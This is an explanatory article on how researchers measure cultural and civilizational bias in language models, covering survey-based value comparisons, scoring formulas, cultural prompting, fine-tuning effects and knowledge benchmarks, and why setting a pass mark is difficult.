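# Measuring Cultural and Civilizational Bias in Language Models, and Why a Pass Mark Is Hard to Set

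## What cultural bias in a language model is

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people all over the world ask them about work, health, marriage, politics and faith. A model is culturally biased if it systematically favours some cultures over others, represents them more, gives more accurate answers about them, or works better for their members. Researchers have written hundreds of papers on the subject, and most of those who test for the bias report that models favour Western cultures and English over other cultures and languages. Nobody has settled how bad a score must be for a model to be unacceptable. The answer depends on what a test measures, whose answers count as correct, and what harm a low score predicts.

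### Culture, civilization and their stand-ins

Culture here means the norms, values, knowledge and habits that a group shares. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who devised one of the field's main instruments, defines it in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. He also calls culture a construct, meaning that nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from what people say and do. Every test of cultural bias therefore measures something observable and relies on inference to connect the result to culture.

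Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers and found none that tried to define culture explicitly. In practice, a team's choice of data determined what it studied as culture, such as food if it collected questions about food, or values if it borrowed survey questions about the family. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these stand-ins proxies. A demographic proxy specifies whose culture is being studied (a country, a language, a religion, an age group), and a semantic proxy specifies which part of it (food, kinship, etiquette). A test about Indonesian festivals uses one of each. Among the 90 papers, 37 used a region as the demographic proxy, 35 used a language and 17 used both.

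Countries and languages are convenient proxies for culture because surveys are organized by country and text by language, but they are crude. Arabic is spoken in more than twenty countries, and a national average for Indonesia blends Jakarta with the rest of the country. Caste matters greatly in India but seldom appears in the tests because, as Adilazuarda and colleagues point out, researchers took their categories from Western debates about diversity. Anthropologists would add that most of these tests give only a "thin" description of culture, an outsider's record of what people believe or do, without the people's own account of why, which a "thick" description would include.

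Civilization is a broader and more disputed idea than culture. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), defined a civilization as "the highest cultural grouping of people" short of the human species. He listed Western, Orthodox, Islamic, Sinic (China and its neighbours), Japanese, Hindu, African, Latin American and Buddhist civilizations. Even Huntington did not treat these divisions as settled. He left open whether Latin America belongs to the West, considered Africa only a possible civilization, and did not count the Buddhist countries as a major one.

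*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' behaviour follows this list. In the study, 11 models wrote passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two argued sides. If behaviour does follow the list, the languages of one civilization should shift together. Some languages did shift together, but the strongest pairs were Spanish with Russian and German with Portuguese. The fit with Huntington's list was 0.02 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Sixteen languages make a small sample, so this result doesn't prove that the pattern is absent.

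### The surveys behind the scores

In the 1970s Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM in 40 countries. Comparing individuals led nowhere. Comparing the average answers of whole countries produced patterns, which Hofstede turned into dimensions, now six of them, each with a scale from 0 to 100:

- power distance, which concerns how a society handles inequality;
- uncertainty avoidance, or how much stress an unknown future causes;
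- individualism versus collectivism;
- masculinity versus femininity, which concerns how men and women divide emotional roles;
- long-term versus short-term orientation;
- indulgence versus restraint.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) shows how researchers apply this to a model. They put Hofstede's questionnaire to it until they have 20 complete sets of answers, the smallest population that Hofstede's manual allows. They average the answers to each question, compute the six dimensions with the manual's formulas, and add up the gaps between the model and a country:

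D = |m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |m₆ − c₆|

Here m is the model's score on a dimension and c is the country's. A model that is off by 10 points on all six dimensions gets a distance of 60, the same as a model that matches five exactly and is off by 60 on the sixth. The "population" is also odd, because it is one model with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, turned up to 2 so that the answers vary. Hofstede warns against applying country dimensions to individual people, an error sociologists call the ecological fallacy. The formula cannot determine whether a chatbot is more like a country or a person.

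The World Values Survey (WVS) is the source researchers use most. It has been run in repeated waves in over 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with its European sister survey, it covered more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in 2024, but tests that use the seventh compare this year's models with answers people gave four to nine years ago.

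Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, summarized the survey as a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly reflects how important religion is. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are to plan their lives independently of their family. Each country is a point, and neighbouring points form cultural zones such as Protestant Europe, Latin America or the Confucian countries. The mapmakers partly choose where to draw the zones, and some editions separate the African and Islamic countries while others merge them.

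A researcher can put the map's questions to a model and plot its answers as one more point, which is easy to read. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes societies as moving from the lower left to the upper right as they grow richer, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". On that theory, a model in the upper right corner is ahead of most of humanity, but someone who rejects the theory will see the model's position as evidence of bias.

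### How a model comes to lean

The first cause is the training text. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 300 papers, attributes the Western outlook of models to training data that comes mostly from the West. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarises two experiments that support this. Ananthram and colleagues used Llama 2, an American model, and Baichuan 2, a Chinese one, and found that more Chinese in the training text reduced Western bias in image understanding, even when the questions were in English. Li and colleagues traced what a model wrote about 110 cultures back to its training text, and found that it reproduced specific symbols for cultures that appear often but wrote generic descriptions of rare ones.

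Later training adds a second layer of bias. Companies show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind, so the model picks up the raters' tastes. Published results often hide whose tastes these are. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, for which OpenAI reported a single "win rate" over its predecessor. That number combines the judgments of people who may have disagreed, and it does not show where they lived. There is some evidence that the choice of feedback makes a difference. Banerjee and colleagues, also in Bhandari's review, considerably reduced culturally harmful answers by training on culturally aligned preferences.

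A language model's country of origin does not by itself predict its cultural lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models against World Values Survey answers from three countries, and none came closest to the population of its own country of origin. Origin may still matter, because the models differed in which countries they fitted.

The language of a question also affects the answer. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, distinguish "model bias", which comes from training, from "inference bias", which comes from the language of the query. In their tests in four languages, the query language influenced answers even to factual questions with one verifiable answer. On disputed questions, both training and query language affected the answers.

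### Five things that researchers call bias

The word covers at least five different failings.

- A model's opinions can sit closer to one population's than to another's. A woman in Lagos asks whether to refuse the husband her parents prefer, and the answer gives her own wishes more weight than most Nigerians would. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 answers to personal dilemmas against WVS data from ten countries and found an individualist lean in all three models tested, strongest for Nigeria.
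- A model can know one culture better. It describes a Christmas dinner in detail and guesses at the dishes for a festival in Taiwan. On the hard questions of CulturalBench, a test that covers 45 regions, models scored below 62% where people scored 92%, as Bhandari reports.
- A model can serve speakers of one language better. A father asks in Swahili how much fever medicine a child may have and gets a worse answer than he would in English. English does not always win, though: Feng and colleagues, in the same review, describe models that answer a cultural question correctly in the local language and fail it in English.
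- A model can treat one culture as the default when the user has named none. An Arabic speaker asks for something to do after prayers, and the model suggests a drink of alcohol.
- A model can hold stereotypes of the others. Somebody asks how a Japanese friend would settle a family quarrel and gets a picture of dutiful obedience that is decades old. Japan was the one country in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* where the models were more collectivist than the population, and the study blames traditional stereotypes. With one country out of ten, that explanation is plausible but not secure.

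A model can have one of these failings without the others. It could know exactly what Nigerians think and still give individualist advice. A developer who pushes a model towards the views of a named country may end up teaching it a stereotype of that country. Any single "cultural bias score" has to leave out some of the five failings or add together things that have no common unit.

### Who is harmed, and how

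Complaints about this looseness predate current models. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology of all kinds. They argue that calling a system biased means saying something is wrong with it, so a paper should explain what is harmful, to whom and why. Many papers did not. 16% had a vague motivation or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often only a concern about performance.

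Blodgett and colleagues also distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes something such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than other groups or ignores its existence. Thirty of the papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. The papers usually measured a stereotype and assumed it would lead to an allocational harm such as a lost job.

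Bhandari repeated the exercise on 20 2025 papers about culture. Three quarters now defined bias concretely, but only 45% gave a clear reason why the behaviour was wrong, 60% named the people directly affected vaguely or not at all, and 80% were vague about how the harm would change anyone's use of the technology. The review has a single author, who stopped collecting papers after judging that there were enough, and each paper moves a percentage by five points. The figures therefore only suggest that the old complaint still applies.

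In one of the 20 papers, Rao and colleagues had models score interview transcripts from British and Indian job seekers. The Indian candidates got lower scores because of their style of English; changing only the names had no effect. This result shows who is disadvantaged and how. Few tests of cultural bias show both, and without that information there is little basis for setting a threshold.

### What a test consists of

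Suppose a team writes 100 questions about family life, asks a model to answer them, and counts how often its answer matches the most common answer among Indonesians in the World Values Survey. The fixed questions and the counting rule make up a benchmark. The Indonesians are the reference population, the people whose answers the test treats as the standard. If a regulator announces in advance that no model scoring below 75 may be sold, 75 is the pass mark. China already applies numerical pass marks to chatbots' answers.

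If the model scores 80, and then 64 after somebody reverses the order of the answer options, the test lacks reliability. A detail that should not matter has changed the result, in this case from a pass to a failure. If the model scores 80 every time but gives Indonesian users advice about their families that most Indonesians would find bizarre, the test lacks validity, which means it does not measure what its makers say it measures.

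A score from a single wording of a request is unreliable. In the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, 88% of the variation in the models' neutral position was between differently worded requests for the same topic, language and model. Some of those requests also asked for a different angle on the topic, so not all of this variation is noise. Averages over ten wordings were fairly stable.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what an unbiased model would do. Some want it to reflect what people in each country think. Others care less about its opinions and want it to know and serve every culture equally well, or at least to favour no culture when the user hasn't named one. Sceptics doubt that current tests measure culture at all, while those who have to approve or buy models want a fixed pass mark anyway. These groups disagree about whether a model should express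 different values in different languages, whose answers should be the standard, and how much each culture should count. They also disagree about whether test scores can be used to judge effects on whole civilizations, and whether anyone can justify a particular pass mark.

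## The view that a model should reflect what people in each country think

People disagree about whether to accept an arranged marriage, end a pregnancy or put an ageing parent in a care home. A chatbot that gives advice on such matters will lean one way or another, whatever its maker intends. If it leans the way Americans or Swedes do, people in Amman and Lagos get advice based on somebody else's convictions, without being asked whether they want it. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that such a model could promote "hegemonic worldviews" and make people's beliefs more alike. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) describe a more everyday harm in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. People who write emails and posts with a model's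 help may come across as more trusting of others, or keener on gender equality, than they are, and their colleagues and readers may judge them by it.

The other half of the argument is that a survey with a representative sample lets people say for themselves what they believe, rather than leaving it to the governments, activists and companies that claim to know. A villager's answer counts as much as a professor's. The survey also produces numbers, which anyone setting a pass mark will need.

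The researchers who built the main tests do not go as far as this argument. Durmus and colleagues set out to measure whether a model over-represents or under-represents certain opinions, but they decline to say what the ideal level of representation would be. The measurements can show that a model is closer to Canada than to Jordan, but concluding that it ought to be closer to Jordan requires the moral argument above.

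### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Durmus and colleagues compiled a benchmark called GlobalOpinionQA. It holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions together with the answers people gave to them. Of these, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The method has three steps:

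1. For each question, record the probability that the model assigns to each answer option.
2. For each country, calculate the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. Compare the two sets of shares question by question, turn each comparison into a similarity between 0 and 1, and average over all the questions.

As a formula, the similarity between model m and country c over n questions is

S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JS(Pₘ, P_c)]

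where Pₘ and P_c are the model's and the country's shares for one question, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To get that distance, mix the two sets of shares half and half. Then calculate how far each set diverges from the mixture, by adding up p × log₂(p/mix) over the options. Average the two divergences and take the square root. Identical answers give a distance of 0, and answers with no overlap give 1.

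In an invented question with two options, the model answers 80/20, country X answers 70/30 and country Y answers 30/70. The mixture of the model's and X's answers is 75/25. The model's answers diverge from this mixture by 0.0101 and X's by 0.0092, for an average of 0.0097. Subtracting the square root of that average, 0.098, from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.90. For Y, the mixture is 55/45 and the divergences are 0.198 and 0.184. The square root of their average is 0.437, so the similarity is about 0.56.

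Most people in Y reject the answer the model favours, yet Y's similarity of 0.56 doesn't look disastrous. The score also depends on conventions that most readers won't check. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same answers give Y a similarity of 0.64. With base 2 but no square root, they give 0.81. On a single question, X scores higher than Y whichever convention is used, but a pass mark of 0.6 would fail the model on Y under one convention and pass it under the other two.

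Another weakness of the measure is that it ignores the order of the options. If the model answers "agree strongly", a population that answers "agree" gets the same distance as one that answers "disagree strongly". Several later studies instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale one set of answers would have to move to match the other.

Durmus and colleagues ran the test on one model, Anthropic's own. Most of its training text was in English, and the people who had rated its answers were mostly North Americans. The company had also trained it on a short list of principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

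"Closest" is a relative term here, since the model's answers could still be far from those of Americans. On one question, which offered a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

### Distance on the cultural map

The second method uses the Inglehart-Welzel map. Tao and colleagues, who published their study in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024, took the ten survey items that underlie it. These cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, along with an index of political priorities and one of the qualities people want in children. If a model's answers put it at (xₘ, yₘ) and a country lies at (x_c, y_c), the bias towards or against that country is the straight-line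 distance:

d = √[(xₘ − x_c)² + (yₘ − y_c)²]

They compared five OpenAI models from 2020 to 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being", or something similar, and for every model except GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten such wordings. All five models were close to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21. Jordan was farthest away at 4.10, followed by Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). The wording of the prompt makes this result more striking, since the average person's values are very different from a typical Finn's.

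The finding has held up on newer and more varied models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28 on that axis, was much nearer the middle than GPT-4o at 3.66. Exact positions deserve little trust, because changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units. The other two models refused some of the questions, so they have no position. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified. Anyone setting a rule based on the map would have to decide whether such a model passes.

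The map also shows that this view is ambiguous. GPT-4o lies 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the two countries are at least 3.9 apart, and any single point on the map must be at least 1.95 from one of them. If a regulator required a distance below 1.5 from every country, no model that gives everybody the same answers could pass. Somebody who wants models to reflect what people in each country think has to choose between a default in the middle, which resembles neither Finns nor Jordanians, and a model whose answers change with the user's country. Most of the research has pursued the second option.

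### Naming the country in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's answers is cultural prompting, which means telling the model whose answers to give. When Durmus and colleagues added the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country. Translating the questions did not have this effect.

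For each of the 107 countries and territories, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as an average human being who was born and lives there.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
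| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Results varied widely between countries. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a person from the country, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Tao and colleagues still recommend the technique because any user can apply it in any language, but they note that with the recent models it failed to help, or did harm, in 19 to 29% of countries. The remaining average distance of 1.57 is roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

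In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which are no longer the newest models. They asked each model 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, and compared four ways of asking. One used only the local language, another mentioned that the user came from the country, a third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the last asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

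Prediction worked best for three of the four models, though the gains were modest. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap, it cut GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270 and Gemini's from 0.366 to 0.291, although Gemini gave a usable answer only 79% of the time. Claude's gap fell only from 0.312 to 0.293, and playing the role of a local person helped it just as much. Mentioning the user's country narrowed GPT-5.4's gap by only 0.007 and slightly widened Qwen's. That condition is probably the closest to ordinary use, because people are more likely to mention where they live than to ask a chatbot to play a local person.

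Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring method. Each model gave one answer per question and condition, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with the spread of answers in a whole population. If a population splits 70/30, the best single answer is still 0.30 away. A gap of 0.270 therefore reflects disagreement within the population as well as the model's errors, and doesn't mean the model was "27% wrong".

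The gains also varied by topic, with answers improving on religion, gender roles and work but hardly at all on trust in institutions or on democracy. Outsiders hold their firmest ideas about other countries on religion and gender, so a model could improve a good deal on those topics by repeating stereotypes that happen to be roughly right. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models' answers with each country's results in successive waves of the survey and found the models better at telling countries apart than at tracking how each country's values changed.

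### Whether better language skills bring a closer fit

Developers might hope that as models get better at Danish or Portuguese, they will also absorb what Danes and Brazilians think, without extra work. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with nine models from three families: Google's Gemma, OLMo from the research institute AI2, and OpenAI's turbo series.

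The researchers asked each model, in one of the four languages, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each reply as for, against or neither. A topic's score was the share of replies in favour, leaving out the neutral ones, so seven for, one against and two neutral gave 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers then ranked the topics by score and compared the ranking with that of a real population, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

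A regression estimated how this fit changes with the models' scores on ordinary language benchmarks, for each family and language, holding constant how consistently each model answers. For Gemma, better language skills went with a closer fit in all four languages. For OLMo, this was true only in Danish and Dutch. For OpenAI's models, there was no relation in Danish and Dutch, and the more capable versions fitted worse in English and Portuguese. With nine models in three families, each of these slopes rests on very few cases. They are enough to refute the idea that better language skills reliably bring a closer cultural fit, but not to establish what does produce it.

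Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models were closer to Americans than to the native speakers of each language. All nine were in English and Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. They suggest that Danish text carries one set of values because nearly all of it comes from one country, whereas Portuguese text mixes several. This is plausible, but the result seems fragile. In their February 2025 preprint, five of six models were closer to Americans in Dutch and none were in Portuguese. By September they had added a model family and replaced the model that labels the replies. Adding models should not change the results for the old ones very much, so the change in labelling is a more likely cause of the difference.

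The best fit that any model reached was about 0.7, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. The two figures come from slightly different formulas, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best model resembled its target population about as well as a fairly dissimilar foreign country does. It also suggests that if the pass mark for Denmark were 0.7, a model that had learned Dutch opinions instead of Danish ones would pass.

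### Training a model towards a country

A developer can go further than prompting and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples of the answers it should give. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the September 2026 study in which no model fitted its home population best, also tested fine-tuning and, unusually, checked how it changed the model's fit to other populations.

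The researchers combined country, sex, age and education into 63 profiles, such as an American man of 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each profile, they asked each model 100 times how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the answers of real people who fit the profile, scaled so that the largest possible value is 1. The five profiles with the worst fit were all American for Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model.

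Each model trained on about 1,000 to 1,200 examples drawn from questions unrelated to religion, and each example taught the group's most common answer. If a model's answers about God also improved, it would have learned something general about the group. Bielik's answers did improve; its distance from the five American profiles fell by 16.8% on average. Qwen's distance from its five Chinese profiles grew by 13.9%, although with so few profiles this could be chance.

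As Bielik improved on the profiles its training targeted, its fit to some other groups got worse. Its fit to Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, improved by 10.4%, but its distance from Chinese profiles rose by 50.2%, and 20 of the 23 Chinese profiles got worse. Before the training, the five profiles it fit worst were all American. Afterwards, all five were Chinese, most of them over 65. The average distance over the 58 untargeted profiles rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant, so a single overall score would have hidden these changes.

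The study describes Bielik's gain as the learning of cultural patterns, but its own figures support the simpler explanation that the training pushed answers up the scale for almost everyone. This brought the answers closer to the views of religious populations and further from those of non-religious ones. The evidence for either explanation is thin, since it comes from one question and three countries, with Slovakia used in place of Poland because the survey's seventh wave has no Polish data. Still, it shows that a fix for one population needs testing on the others.

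### Matching the average and losing the spread

A model can come close to a country's average answer without reflecting the range of answers people there give. In the same study, Google's Gemma3-12B answered 7 for nearly every profile, whatever the country. The average American answer is 6.7, so the model is off by only 0.3 on averages. But 39% of Americans answer 10, a second cluster answers 1, and hardly any answer 7. The model's answers would have to move by an average of about 2.6 points on the ten-point scale to match the real ones.

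The cultural map cannot show whether a model reflects disagreement within a country, because it uses country averages. If half a country answers 1 on abortion and the other half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 will match the average almost exactly. GlobalOpinionQA does better because it compares the whole distribution of answers within each country. When Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults, their model called it morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, while about 31% of Russians choose that answer. Once the prompt named Russia, the model chose it 73.9% of the time, going from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians. Across all the questions, however, naming Russia brought the model's answers closer to those of Russians.

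Fine-tuning makes the loss of diversity much worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then gave the models the demographic details of other respondents and scored the answers for alignment and diversity. Alignment measures how close a model comes to what the real respondent said, and diversity measures how much its answers differ between people from different countries. Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell from above 17.5 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 among real people. The trained models used between 1.06 and 1.71 different options per question on average, while people used 3.61.

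The scoring method explains much of this. Suppose that 70% of a country chooses A and 30% chooses B, and that the demographic details don't reveal who chose which. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time matches the country's split exactly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen respondent only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers A agrees 70% of the time. Training for this score, or setting a pass mark of 65% on it, therefore selects the model that never gives the minority's answer.

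Not every result fits this explanation. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues see this as the models choosing a safe middle option that lies near everybody's answer. But an answer that more than half of people give already has the smallest average distance from everyone, so "somewhat" would have been the safer choice, and the models' answer to at least that question needs another explanation. The study tested only small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and one kind of fine-tuning, so larger commercial models may not flatten opinion as badly.

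It is less clear how a model should use the spread of opinion in a country. A model that simulates polls should reproduce it. A chatbot that gives advice shouldn't do so literally, by telling a random 30% of Jordanian users what the Jordanian minority thinks. A sensible answer to one person would say that people in the country disagree, roughly how many take each side, and why. The imagined surveys of Rystrøm and colleagues come closest to testing for such an answer, since the model has to write ten opinions instead of one. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for it, and records a refusal if the model declines to pick an option because people in the country are divided.

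## The view that a model should know and serve every culture equally well

People who take this view ask whether a model knows and serves each culture as well as the next, and set aside whose opinions it should hold. A devout grandmother and her secular granddaughter in Amman may never agree on what a chatbot should say about arranged marriage. But both want it to know when Ramadan begins, how to address an older neighbour and what Jordanian law says about a broken lease, and both want its answers in Arabic to be as good as its answers in English. If the same product gives a Hausa speaker worse answers than an English speaker, people can call that unfair without a theory of values.

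Many of the mistakes are also easy to recognise. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of recommending chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death, and red ink for name tags in South Korea. Either recommendation would fail the user, whatever the user's politics. Many people could suffer from such mistakes, since about 80% of the world doesn't speak English as a primary language, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025). A knowledge test also has a natural top score, 100%, which makes a pass mark look easier to set for knowledge than for opinions.

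### Questions that local people write and answer

Everyday facts, such as what people keep in their backyards or eat on birthdays, seldom appear in Wikipedia and so may be missing from a model's training text. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models know such facts. At least two native speakers from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, from food to working life. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one place, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place then gave up to three answers to each question, and one or two others removed nonsensical answers and merged variants.

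In the short-answer format, a model's reply counts as correct if any of the five people gave it. In the multiple-choice format, the wrong options are answers from other countries, so the model has to pick out the answer particular to the country in question. With 13 languages and both formats, the 500 templates produce about 52,600 questions. Few of these have a single true answer, and on average 3.16 of the five people agreed on the most common one.

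The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States, 51% on Iran in Persian and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 did best overall, but its scores on its best and worst cultures were still 57 points apart. Language explains only part of such gaps, because GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when both sets of questions were in Korean. Asking in the local language helped when that language has plenty of text online. For languages with little text online, such as Amharic and Hausa, models did better in English.

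Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked their questions more thoroughly for *CulturalBench*. Five people independently verified each of the 1,696 questions, which cover 17 topics and places including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. The easy version is multiple choice with four options. The hard version presents the same options one at a time, as true or false, and gives credit only if the model judges all four correctly. Random guessing scores 25% on the easy version and about 6% on the hard one.

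Arithmetic partly explains the 31-point gap between people and the best model on the hard version. A model that judges 89% of single statements correctly gets all four right only about 63% of the time, if its errors are independent. But models also had trouble with questions that have several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people use, because they settled on one. GPT-4o outscored Mistral on Europe and DeepSeek on China, the home regions of those models' developers. Myung and colleagues had found the opposite for China, where Alibaba's Qwen came first, so a home advantage seems to depend on the test and the models in it.

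### What translated exams measure

The cheapest way to test a model in Swahili is to translate an English exam. The usual choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to American law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of these questions and mark those that require knowledge of a culture, a place or a dialect. The annotators marked 28%. Of the questions with a cultural label, 86.5% concerned the West, and nearly three quarters of the Western ones required knowledge of the United States. One, for example, is about voting behaviour there. A model that answers it correctly in Swahili shows knowledge of the United States, which is of limited use to Swahili speakers in Dar es Salaam.

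Translation also adds errors. Singh and colleagues made their own version in 42 languages, using professional or volunteer translators for 25 and machine translation for most of the rest. They kept the original questions but labelled the culturally sensitive ones so that anyone can score them separately. Models did worse on both kinds of question in languages with little text online, so people who use those languages get worse answers even in subjects like physics, where culture hardly matters.

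In each language, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, then separately on the questions labelled culturally neutral and those labelled culturally sensitive. Their table of rank changes shows that the average shifts they report, 3.7 places on neutral questions and 7.3 on sensitive ones, are the combined moves of all 14 models in a language. A typical model therefore moved about half a place on the sensitive questions. Some of the largest changes were in Chinese, where 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, fell three places.

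These results don't show that Qwen 2.5 7B knows Chinese culture badly, since most of the sensitive questions are about the West. Science and mathematics also make up a third of the annotated sample but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions, so a model that is strong in science loses its advantage on those questions, whatever it knows about culture. The changes in rank do show that a single multilingual score depends on the mix of questions. A buyer in Beijing who picks the top model on translated MMLU is therefore selecting partly for knowledge of America.

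Developers have used the same exam to report results by language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which described the model's abilities and risks at its release in August 2025, gives scores on translated MMLU. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, an article from the language industry, describes the results as marginal gains or even slight declines compared with some of OpenAI's earlier models. Three months after the release, OpenAI called the professionally translated version of the exam saturated, meaning that the top models all get similarly high scores. Readers can learn from these scores how well a model's performance on a largely American exam holds up in translation, but very little about how it would handle, for example, questions about a Bengali wedding.

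### Which tests are nearly solved

Language models can now answer nearly all multiple-choice questions about everyday life correctly. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more pairings of a language and a place, including Irish in Ireland and Tamil in Sri Lanka, and ran a competition on it. The winning multiple-choice system, built on GPT-5-mini, averaged 94.8% on the new data, and its lowest score was 87%, for Saudi Arabia.

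On short-answer questions, the best team averaged 59.5%, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. For Morocco, GPT-4.1 scored 84.9% on multiple-choice questions in English, 43.4% on short-answer questions in English, and 31.2% on short-answer questions in Moroccan Arabic. If a regulator set a pass mark of 80%, whether GPT-4.1 passed for Morocco would depend on the question format.

The scoring probably accounts for some of the missing 40%. The competition used exact matching, so a reply that differs from the local people's wording can fail even if any of them would accept it. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic scorer had. It is also suspicious that the best team, which gave the newer GPT-5.2 a database of regional facts to search, did no better than GPT-4.1 alone. If the models had only lacked knowledge,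 the database should have helped more.

Old questions also lose their value once models have been trained on them. Some teams got perfect scores for China on the original BLEnD data, which has been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that Gemini and GPT-5 had been trained on it, so they based the official results on the new questions. Any pass mark tied to a published test will have this problem, because a developer can unintentionally train a model on the test questions and pass as a result.

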